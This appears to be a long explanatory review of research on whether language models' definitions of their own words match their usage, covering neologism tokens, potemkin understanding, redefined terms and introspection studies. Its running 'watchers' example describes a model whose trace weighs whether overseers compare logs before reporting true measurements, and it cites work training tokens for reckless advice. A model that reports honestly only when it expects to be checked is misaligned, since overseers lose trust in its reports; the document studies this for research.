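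The wording around the token also affects the result. Hewitt and colleagues trained some tokens with only one form of request. Five of these tokens closed 101% of the gap on average with that request, but 75% with other wordings. When training used varied requests and kept the embedding from growing too large, the average for other wordings rose to 105%. A definition that passes the test in only one sentence frame might pass because of that frame.

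### When a correct description fails

A low score doesn't prove that a description is wrong. The model may be unable to follow it, or may not connect it with the behaviour. Researchers can check the first possibility by substituting the instruction that produced the training data. When Park and colleagues did this, the instruction closed 94.8% of the gap for short answers and 85.7% for answers suited to children, compared with 95.5% and 69.2% for the tokens. A self-verbalization that scored 30% on either concept would therefore be a poor description, since Mistral could follow a better one.

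*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) shows the second possibility in an experiment on safety training. Africa and Holmes trained new tokens, in models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, to stand for bad habits such as giving reckless advice about extreme sports. They then fine-tuned each model on examples of the habit with the token in front, so that the model would connect the habit with the token and not with any English phrase. Next they tried 21 typed prompts, including the habit's English name and descriptions of it. For sports and finance, the most effective prompt raised the danger score at most 0.02 above the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The descriptions were accurate but didn't have the token's effect. Africa and Holmes designed the training to produce this result, and on medical advice some prompts brought the habit back. Still, ordinary training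 might occasionally tie a behaviour to one word in the same way, and a plug-in test would then reject a true definition.

### Are machine-only synonyms really machine-only?

Hewitt and colleagues say that, to people, "lack" and "unrivaled" seem unrelated, but they report no human ratings in the main text or appendix, so this is their own judgment. Some of the words have ordinary explanations. A "lack answer" could be an answer with things missing, which fairly describes "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." A "tiny" answer may score higher for wrongness because it leaves out something important. "Statement", which beat "lack" with 86%, is a fairly natural word for a single sentence.

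Another possible explanation is spelling. The paper notes that "lack" has no word pieces in common with synonyms such as "laconic". But Papernotes' *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, an unofficial summary of the 2026 conference version, reports that GPT-5 also gave shorter answers to "lack" and sometimes mentioned "laconic". If this second-hand report is right, GPT-5 may have treated "lack" as a mistake for "laconic", which a person could do too.

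A test with people would cost little to run. Each participant sees a question, two answers to it (Gemma's usual long one and a terse one), and the request "Give me a lack answer." They choose the answer that the person making the request probably wanted, or say that they can't tell. A second group sees "record" instead of "lack", and a third sees "short". "Record" is a good control because Gemma listed it as a synonym for the single-sentence token, but using it didn't change the length of the answers. Each participant should see only one of these words, since anyone who sees several will guess what the study is about.

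Suppose 90% of participants choose the terse answer for "short", 52% for "record" and 55% for "lack". People then see hardly any connection between "lack" and brevity, so the claim that the word is machine-only holds. If 80% choose the terse answer for "lack", people share the association and the word isn't machine-only. With 100 participants per word, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about ten points, which is small enough to tell these two outcomes apart.

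Asking other people how similar "lack" and "short" are in meaning would also help. They might rate the two words as unrelated and still guess correctly what a "lack answer" is. In that case, the researchers' intuition about the words' dictionary meanings would be right, but their conclusion about how people would respond to the request would be wrong. The study should include every synonym the model listed, not just the ones that worked or looked strange.

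### Words the model already has

Most later work has used new tokens to control models, not to get definitions from them. *Skill Neologisms*, for example, uses them to add skills without changing the rest of the model. Hewitt and colleagues' averages come from one model with four billion parameters and from concepts that people already have. They also trained a token for answers to which Gemini assigns higher probability, a concept with no obvious English name, but measured only how well the token worked, not how Gemma would define it. According to the blog post, nobody has worked out when self-verbalization succeeds.

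*Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025) applies a related idea to existing words by building two thesauruses. The first groups phrases that change a model's output in similar ways when added to a prompt. The second records which phrases people expect to have similar effects. Two phrases that are close in the first but far apart in the second would be machine-only synonyms, with evidence that people expect them to have different effects. The comparison can also find phrases that people treat as alike and the model doesn't.

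For "watchers", there is no training data to aim at, so the target has to be the model's behaviour with the word itself. A researcher could stop a trace after "The watchers may compare the two logs, so", let the model continue many times, and count how often it goes on to report the true measurements. They could then repeat this with a neutral word and with each candidate definition. These figures are invented:

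| Wording | True measurements reported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Someone" (neutral word) | 40% | 0% |
| "The people who review my work" | 45% | 25% |
| "The program that grades my work" | 58% | 90% |
| "The watchers" (original) | 60% | 100% |

These results would favour reading "watchers" as the grading program, even if the model had defined the word as people. They wouldn't be conclusive, because the model might be more careful around programs for some other reason. The researcher would also have to replace "watchers" everywhere in the trace, or the model could pick up the original sense from an earlier sentence. If "someone" and "the watchers" both led to true reports 60% of the time, the formula would divide by zero. The word might then be a leftover habit, or its meaning might not matter for this decision, and the test would provide no evidence about either definition.

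## Whether a model uses a word as it defines it

A researcher can check whether a model's definition of a word predicts where the model writes it, rather than replacing the word with its definition as in plug-in evaluation. If the model defines "watchers" as the people who review its work, the word shouldn't appear in traces where only a script checks the output.

### Turning a definition into predictions

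The test could go like this:

1. Ask the model for its definition and record it before anyone looks at the test passages.
2. Collect fresh passages from tasks that played no part in getting the definition. Some should contain "watchers". In others, the model should refer to something that observes, checks or scores it, but by another name.
3. Blank out the name in every passage.
4. Give the definition and the passages to someone who has never seen the traces, and ask which blanks held "watchers".

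The passages with other names are necessary because a very broad definition can't fail on passages that all contain the word. Suppose there are 100 passages and the model wrote "watchers" in 40 of them (the figures are invented):

| Definition | Blanks predicted to hold "watchers" | Correct predictions | Share of predictions that were correct | Share of real uses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The people who review my work" | 50 | 15 | 30% | 38% |
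| "Whatever scores my output" | 45 | 34 | 76% | 85% |
| "Anything connected with the test" | 100 | 40 | 40% | 100% |

Someone who picked blanks at random would be right 40% of the time, so using the first definition is worse than having no definition. The third covers every use, but only because it excludes nothing. Even a perfect definition would miss some cases, since a model's choice between "watchers" and "graders" may not depend on meaning. A fair upper limit is the score of a person who has read a few dozen real uses but no definition.

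A correct dictionary definition can fail this test because the model may have learned it from ordinary English before reinforcement learning changed how it uses the word. Somebody could then write a definition that fits the new use better. The model may also be using the word in its ordinary sense but be bad at recognising what falls under it, as a person may know that a sonnet has 14 lines and still miscount them. In that case the definition is fine, but the model applies the word unreliably.

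Fluency doesn't distinguish a good definition from a bad one. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on terms that don't exist. The models wrongly treated a term as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The models that most often declined to explain fake terms also tended to decline more often on real ones, so their refusals weren't very selective.

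### Good definitions and bad examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give the best-known evidence that models can define words they can't apply. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but when asked to write text with that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme. It then seemed to recognise that they didn't. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

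"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as "slant rhyme", "Pareto optimality" and "sunk cost fallacy". The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct. They then gave each model three kinds of task on the concepts it had defined correctly. The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on these tasks, doubled for classification so that guessing between "yes" and "no" would score 1.

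| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The models differed a good deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 23% of the writing tasks wrong and Qwen2-VL got 62% wrong.

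Mancoridis and colleagues use these results to argue that exams designed for people are poor tests of models. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives 1 to the texts that count as valid and 0 to the others. One interpretation, f\*, is correct, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions for which

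if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who gets the few questions in S right must have understood the concept. Short exams can work for people because their misunderstandings follow patterns. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. A model might have an interpretation that no person has, so it could get everything in S right and still be wrong elsewhere, which the paper calls potemkin understanding.

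A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, disputes the claim about people. It argues that students memorise definitions for exams without being able to use them, and that Mancoridis and colleagues offer no proof that a given set of questions is a keystone. It also objects that they had no human participants do the same tasks. The post's author finds it odd that the examples for psychological bias came from 40 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they are overreacting, although behavioural scientists labelled them. The author also objects to the doubling and tries to undo it by halving all the rates, which gives about 20% for writing and editing. But the paper doubled only the classification rate, so the other rates should not have been halved. The author still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people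 would fail less often.

Mancoridis and colleagues address two of these objections in the paper. Because a single definition may be too small a keystone, they simulated larger ones that also required correct answers to several classification questions. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more such questions correctly. The larger keystones improved the results only modestly. Getting all ten right is a demanding standard, because a model that gets each question right 90% of the time will meet it only about 35% of the time. In response to the objection that the tasks were too hard for people, they give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make.

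The lack of a human baseline seriously weakens the argument about exams, because that argument depends on people and models failing differently. It matters much less for checking whether a model uses a word as it defines it. If a model defines "slant rhyme" correctly but 40% of the slant rhymes it writes are not slant rhymes, its definition is a poor guide to how it uses the term, even if students do just as badly.

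### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models had a consistent but wrong idea of each concept or no consistent idea. They asked a model to write an example or a non-example of, say, a slant rhyme. In a separate query, they showed the model its own text and asked whether it was a slant rhyme. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did so only about 2% of the time, although it got 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong.

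For a word like "watchers", this difference determines whether a better definition is worth looking for. If a model uses the word consistently but not as it defines it, someone could study those uses and write a definition that fits them. If the model applies the word to something in one query and rejects it for the same thing in the next, no definition will predict its uses well. DeepSeek-R1's consistency is hard to interpret, though, because a model that misses an error while writing may miss it again while checking.

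A more general test had each model write new questions on a topic, answer them and grade its own answers. The model also had to write slightly wrong answers and grade those. The grade differed from the intended one about 31% of the time. One question was how two people are related if one person's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. Claude correctly answered that they are third cousins, but then graded the answer as wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also approve its own mistakes. But their method counts some failures that have little to do with concepts, such as a "slightly wrong" answer that turned out to be correct.

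These models are all from 2025 or earlier. A later study found a similar gap between description and action for strategies rather than word meanings. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on a game about competing sellers in a market. GPT-4.1 mini described the correct strategy in 19% to 33% of cases, depending on the prompt, but carried it out in only 1 of 135. With one prompt, GPT-5 mini described the correct strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried it out in 25.9%, and the paper concludes that the gap had closed. But its table lists a gap of 14.8% for that prompt. The other columns suggest that this figure counts cases with a correct description and a wrong action. If so, GPT-5 mini failed to carry out four of the seven strategies it had described correctly, and acted correctly in four cases where its description was wrong. Matching totals can hide disagreement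 here, as they can when people sort occurrences of a word by sense.

### Familiar words with a local meaning

Contracts, manuals and online communities often give an ordinary word a special meaning. In many game communities, a "tank" is a player who takes hits to protect the group. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested how models interpret such words without the definition. One of their contracts defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in Exhibit A, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. When asked whether that clause covers a similar name that isn't on the list, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answered correctly only if it was given the definition.

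In their most controlled experiment, Wu and Xiao made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The terms included ordinary words with new meanings, invented words, and ordinary words in their usual sense. Each multiple-choice question had four options. Without definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of the questions about redefined words wrong, compared with 25% for invented words and 15% for words in their usual sense. GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model from OpenAI, made fewer errors but in the same order (37%, 13% and 4%). Both models probably did worst on redefined words because they defaulted to the usual meanings.

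Wu and Xiao then gave V4 Flash three kinds of explanation for the terms in 761 questions. A model wrote one kind from the source. V4 Flash wrote another, given the field but not the source.

| Explanation supplied | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | – | – |
| The source's definition | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
| A gloss written from the source | 94.9% | 196 | 6 |
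| V4 Flash's own gloss | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

Some of the improvement may come from matching words, because the correct option often shared words with the explanation. On the 180 questions where a check for such overlap found no clue in any of the three texts, accuracy was 61.7% with no explanation, 91.1% with the source's definition and 54.4% with V4 Flash's own gloss.

In the last row of the table, adding V4 Flash's own gloss changed 165 answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong, more than a fifth of the total. If V4 Flash had already been reading the terms according to that gloss, adding it should have changed little. It may therefore have been reading many of them differently from how it defined them, perhaps by using clues from the passage, though Wu and Xiao don't discuss this. The model's answers also varied for other reasons. Of the 229 questions it first got wrong, it got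 61 right in all ten later attempts with no explanation added. Adding an irrelevant note of the same length could show how much change to expect without the gloss.

Repeating the questions didn't reliably expose the errors. On 93 of those 229 questions, V4 Flash gave the same wrong answer in all ten later attempts, and a majority vote was still wrong on 142. For redefined ordinary words, the AUC was 0.56 for agreement between attempts and 0.46 for stated confidence, so neither was much better than guessing. So a model may define a word the same way 20 times out of 20 and still be wrong about it.

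On real contracts, supplying the contract's own definitions raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. This fixed 163 errors but made 83 correct answers wrong, and about half of the original errors remained. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, including a redacted exhibit. Some questions were also faulty, because models had drafted both the questions and the answer key. One of the two researchers reviewed 27 questions, mostly ones that checking models had disagreed about, and judged 14 to be invalid or not well enough supported by the source. Most of the answer key remains unchecked, so the contract figures are less reliable than those for the made-up vocabularies.

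Wu and Xiao also used embedding similarity to measure how far a model's own gloss was from the source's definition. The rank correlation between this distance and the share of questions that the source's definition fixed was 0.45 for the made-up terms, 0.18 for terms from Reddit communities, and about −0.09 for terms from a cryptocurrency exchange's documentation. The distance between two definitions is therefore a weak guide to whether they lead to different answers.

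These terms all came from other people. Nobody has tested whether a model also falls back on ordinary English when it defines words that took on new, unwritten meanings during its own training. If it does, it will define "watchers" as people who watch, however often someone asks, while using the word for a grading script. V4 Flash's results with the trading desk's terms may not carry over, because it had never seen the desk's meanings, whereas a model whose vocabulary drifted has at least produced the new use itself. A researcher could test this by training a small model to use a familiar word in a new sense, without ever showing it a definition, and then asking it what the word means.

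### Whether models follow and recognise definitions

Any test that puts a definition into a prompt relies on the model to use it. Wu and Xiao checked this with 1,244 human-written items in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63.0%. Without the redefinition, both OpenAI models used the usual meaning about 98% of the time. The best current models therefore almost always apply a short, explicit redefinition. This doesn't refute the potemkin results, since choosing an answer under a new definition is probably easier than writing a sonnet.

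Older models were much less likely to follow a definition that conflicted with the usual meaning of a familiar label. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) gave four models definitions of the labels in a classification task, sometimes swapping the definitions between labels. In one task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true ("entailment"), rules it out ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). The researchers scored the answers against the ordinary labels even when the definitions were swapped, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct definitions and an average of 0.74 with the swapped ones.

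Mohammadi and colleagues conclude from the swapping experiment that models generally give priority to the definitions in the prompt. For GPT-4 on this task, the numbers point the other way. There are five ways to mismatch three labels and three definitions. Three of them leave one label with its own definition, and a model that followed the definitions perfectly would score 0 on those if the labels were equally common. The other two leave no label in place, and it would score −0.5. The average would be

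(3 × 0 + 2 × (−0.5)) / 5 = −0.2

GPT-4's score of 0.74 is far closer to the 0.83 it would have got by ignoring the definitions. It also scored 0.83 with a subtly wrong set in which, for example, entailment required only that the second sentence could be true. With a plainly wrong set, it declined to answer. Definitions had more effect when GPT-4 sorted posts about mental health, where swapping them cut its score from 0.35 to 0.17. So before putting a candidate definition of "watchers" into a prompt, a researcher should confirm that a very different definition changes the model's behaviour.

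Asking a model whether a given definition is correct may be quicker, but the answers can be unreliable. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 4,618 definitions from an international standard and a falsified version of each. They made the false versions by deleting a phrase or replacing some words. For example, they cut "of a neural network" from the definition of "hyperparameter". Most of the models caught the false definitions but also rejected many correct ones, sometimes with made-up reasons. The researchers had expected the models to accept the correct definitions and miss the subtle errors. Opus 4.6 was too lenient, and often identified a problem but accepted the definition anyway.

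The test itself may have caused some of the rejections. The prompt that Ejaz and colleagues print has a slot for the definition but none for the term, so if they filled the slot with the definition alone, the models had to infer which word it defined. Deleting a phrase can also leave a definition that is loose but not false. Still, a model's verdict on a single definition is hard to interpret without knowing how often it rejects definitions in general. If a model rejects "the people who review my work" as a definition of "watchers", a researcher should ask the same question about several clearly wrong definitions, such as "the people who wrote the dictionary", and see whether the model rejects those any more often.

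## Whether a model knows more about its own words than an outside observer does

A model that defines its own word correctly may have some record of how it came to use the word, or it may only have reread the passage, as any outsider could. A researcher can test this by giving the same passage to a second model and asking what the first one meant. If the second model's answer is just as accurate, the first model's definition doesn't show privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same text lacks. The definition may still be right, since the passage may have made the meaning clear to both models.

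*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, calls the opposing idea the privileged access hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model can, with suitable prompting, draw on internal variables that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour. Researchers often call this "introspection", but *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* warns that the technical sense of the word is much narrower than the everyday one. In one influential definition, a model introspects if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not.

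### People who explain themselves as a stranger would

Psychologists have used the same kind of control on people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often have no access to the causes of their own judgments and explain those judgments with general theories about what tends to cause what.

In one of their experiments, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some got a version without a passage describing the baby's messy crib. Leaving the passage out made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. The experimenters then showed the passage to students whose version had lacked it and asked what effect it would have had. Their predictions were very close to the mistaken reports of the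 students who had read it.

Nisbett and Wilson found the same match between participants and outsiders in several other studies. If participants had relied on memories of their own reactions, they should have done better than outsiders, who could only guess. The theory also explains correct reports. Someone who says "I stopped because the light turned red" is usually right, but a passer-by would have given the same reason.

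A model that defines "watchers" may be in the same position, since its training text contains many examples of people explaining what words mean. But a match with outsiders doesn't prove that nobody looked inward, since the participants may have done so and reached the same conclusion. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that their studies don't rule out accurate reports of such processes, for example when someone interrupts people mid-thought and tells them to pay attention.

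### Judgments about grammar

What a word means is a question about language. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether a model's answers to questions about language reflect its own internal knowledge. The study used 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps" (an invented example).

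They measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences:

Δ_direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

If the model makes the first sentence 20 times as probable as the second, Δ_direct is about 3. The other measure, Δ_meta, comes from asking the model metalinguistic questions, meaning questions about language, such as which sentence is better English, and comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers in the same way. The direct measure is useful here because it gives the right answer to a question about the model's own knowledge, and such answers are rarely available.

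If a model has privileged access, its Δ_meta should track its own Δ_direct better than it tracks another model's. But a model could pass this test without that access, simply because the other model is too different from it. A very similar model might predict its Δ_direct just as well. Song and colleagues therefore included models that differed only in their random seed, and checked whether a model predicted its own probabilities better than the similarity between models would explain.

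The models had no advantage in reporting their own probabilities. They answered the grammar questions well above chance, but their answers agreed only weakly with their own probabilities (a kappa of about 0.25). On the 294 pairs on which models disagreed enough to be informative, the correlation between the preferences models gave when asked (Δ_meta) and the preferences in their probabilities (Δ_direct) never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Once the analysis controlled for similarity between models, the models' answers matched their own probabilities slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, in which models chose the likelier next word in news, Wikipedia articles, nonsense sentences and random strings of words, also found no advantage.

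So a model can know a lot about English and still be a poor source on how it uses English itself. The weak correlations limit this conclusion, because when a model's answers barely track any model's probabilities, an advantage with its own would be hard to detect. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better, and they did not train the models to report on themselves.

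### The dispute about temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. The probabilities become about 94% and 6% at 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at 2. The user or developer chooses the setting, and it does not appear in the prompt.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to judge whether its temperature was high or low. In some cases it answered correctly by commenting on how predictable its recent text was. They call this a minimal example of introspection. They define a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. Here the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the report.

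Comșa and Shanahan's definition does exclude some reports. When Gemini wrote a poem about elephants, its description of its creative process included reading the poem aloud several times. They attribute this claim to imitation of human writers.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think the definition is too broad. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer. He can correctly report that he has a fever, and the fever caused his report, but anyone in the room could have learned about it the same way. They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

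They then asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence, and to judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting was. In a second experiment, each model also judged the temperature used for sentences that it or another model had written earlier. Models did no better when reflecting on their own temperature than when judging another model's.

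This second result is weaker than it sounds, because neither the models nor the outside judges did better than chance, which shows that none of them could do the task. The comparison was also slightly unfair, because the models wrote their self-reflections at the temperature under test, which went as high as 2, while the outside judges ran at 0. The first experiment is more convincing because it shows which clue the models were using.

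Whether a model's explanation of "watchers" counts as introspection depends on the definition of introspection. A model that rereads its own trace and works out what the word meant would be introspecting by Comșa and Shanahan's standard, but not by the stricter one. A researcher could get the same answer from any other model that reads well.

### Models that predict themselves better than others do

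The best-known positive result comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether models could predict their own answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model was asked what the second character of its answer would be if it had to complete a given sentence, or whether it would pick the option that makes more money. The model had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought, and the researchers then ran the real prompt separately to check the prediction.

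Models predicted their own behaviour poorly without fine-tuning, so Binder and colleagues fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of it. GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. This suggests that the examples did not contain everything there was to learn about Llama 70B's behaviour.

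In another experiment, they changed a model's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. Its predictions of what it would do shifted towards its new behaviour, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised facts about how it used to behave.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate themselves. When asked for the second character of its answer, a model may compute the answer internally and read off that character. An outsider can't do this because it would compute its own answer. This is privileged access of a limited kind. It could help a model predict whether it would write "watchers" in a new scenario, but wouldn't show why. The method also failed on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story, and a trace about log files is long too.

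Song and colleagues add, in their study of grammar, that Binder's team did not control for how similar the models were. GPT-4o differs from Llama in many ways, so a second Llama trained from a different random seed would have been a stricter comparison.

### Preferences learned from examples

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to asking why a model does what it does. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. Each character had five random weights between −100 and +100 for features of the options, such as a flat's ceiling height and floor area, and always picked the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The weights never appeared in the training data.

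After fine-tuning, the researchers used 5,000 new choices to estimate how heavily each model weighted each feature. In separate conversations, they asked the models what weights they were using. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at r = .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o mini. Before fine-tuning, the same models' reports correlated with those estimates at only .10 and −.01, so common sense about what matters in a flat can't explain the result.

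Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to .74 and .75. It also raised the correlations for preferences that the models already had, from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about .80, which suggests that Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism doesn't apply to every kind of decision.

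Plunkett and colleagues themselves offer another explanation. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may have taught the model to choose like Macbeth and, as a side effect, to describe his taste. A person who studied 50 of his choices would learn both. The model could then report the weights correctly without drawing on whatever drives its own choices.

The experiment also didn't include an outside observer with the same evidence as the fine-tuned models. The untrained models had not been given examples of Macbeth's choices, so the fine-tuned models' better performance shows only that they had learned something. The random weights that Plunkett's team started from correlated at .84 with the weights GPT-4o ended up using. Anyone who worked out Macbeth's original weights from the examples could therefore have described GPT-4o's preferences much better than GPT-4o did.

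The result is encouraging for checking definitions, though, because it suggests, as Gemma's better definitions of its new tokens do, that a model could explain a sense of "watchers" it picked up in training even if no text spelled that sense out.

### Where the evidence stood in 2026

Later experiments that used a second model as the outside observer have produced conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. The outside model predicted as well as the model itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also reports no consistent advantage for a model explaining its own behaviour, and finds that the explainer's general ability matters at least as much. But in *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model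 trained to explain itself did better than an external explainer, which scored 78.5%.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted what it would answer about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

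NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. The models' own explanations scored between 11% and 37%. They helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

This is good evidence that a model's explanations contain information about its behaviour that outsiders miss. But these outsiders, unlike Binder's, had not trained on thousands of examples of the model's behaviour, which might have given them some of the missing information. A model that tends to give age a lot of weight may also tend to mention age in its explanations, even without any access to how it made the decision. Some explanations were badly wrong. In a traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve into four women, citing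 a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved into the men when the researchers swapped the sexes.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows that the outside observer can be much simpler than a language model. It re-examines experiments in which researchers measured a model's internal activity as it read some sentences, turned the measurements into labels, and showed the model the sentences with their labels. If the model could then label new sentences, the researchers concluded that it could monitor its own activity. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that saw only the embeddings of the input words, before the model had processed them, and it did as well as the models or better. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label.

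A second task used prompts that contradicted what a model had learned, for instance by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict a label for how strongly its internal activity favoured the learned answer. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, and a classifier given only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% and 57%.

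Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense. A model uses its internal states to classify film reviews, but nobody thinks it is introspecting about them. They want evidence that the model represents its own states as states, and think that neither Binder's nor Plunkett's work provides it. They raise a similar doubt about experiments that inject concepts into a model's activations. Someone who only wants to know what "watchers" refers to can set a lower standard. If a model reliably gets this right by simulating itself, its definition is useful whether or not the process counts as introspection.

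Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, tested whether models can control their internal states without changing what they write. They told four open models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score. The score was based on the model's internal activity, for example on how positive the sentence registered there, but the models were not told this. On one dataset, measured positivity rose over the session whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random. Some effects of the feedback were statistically significant, but they were small and varied between models and datasets.

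Changing an internal state is probably harder than reporting it, so these models might still be able to describe states they can't control. Because the sentence never changes in this design, a model can't succeed by writing something more cheerful. A test of definitions likewise needs passages whose wording doesn't reveal the meaning.

### The second-model control for "gated on"

"Gated on" would be a practical term to test, since it resembles the "owner-gated" of Claudish. Suppose a coding agent reports, "The release is gated on the security scan." (This example and all the figures below are invented.) The sentence could mean that the release has to wait until the scan finishes, or that it can go ahead only if the scan finds no problems. The test could run like this:

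1. Collect passages containing "gated on" from two models, X and Y. Keep those that human readers can't settle.
2. For each passage, restart the author from that point many times with a scan that finishes and reports a problem. Record whether it usually releases the software. Do the same with a neutral wording such as "waiting for", and drop the passage if the author does the same thing under both wordings, because it may just be cautious about failed scans.
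3. Let X and Y study the same few hundred other uses of the term by both authors, along with what each author went on to do.
4. Ask X and Y what the term means in every test passage, including the other's. Give both the full original conversation and any chain of thought, or the author may win only because it has more text.
5. Have someone who doesn't know which model wrote which definition use each one to predict what the author did.

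Without the study period in step 3, X might do better on its own passages just because it is used to its own dialect. The table shows the share of correct predictions for two possible results.

| Explainer | First result: X's passages | First result: Y's passages | Second result: X's passages | Second result: Y's passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 78% | 80% | 78% | 70% |
| Y | 70% | 72% | 70% | 76% |

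On X's own passages, X leads by eight points in both cases. In the first result it leads by eight points on Y's passages too, so it is simply better at explaining text. To remove that difference in ability, subtract the average for explaining the other model from the average for explaining oneself:

First result: (78 + 72)/2 − (80 + 70)/2 = 0 points

Second result: (78 + 76)/2 − (70 + 70)/2 = 7 points

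Only the second result would be evidence of privileged access, and only if the sample were large enough. If exactly one of the two models is right on about a quarter of the passages, then with 100 passages from each author the margin of error is about seven points, and the advantage could be luck. With 400 from each, the margin falls to about three and a half points.

The next test would replace Y with a near-twin of X, such as a version trained from a different seed. If X still did better on its own passages, the evidence would be much stronger, because similarity could no longer explain the result. If the twin did equally well, X's earlier advantage probably came from something the two models share, and a researcher could ask either one about X's passages.

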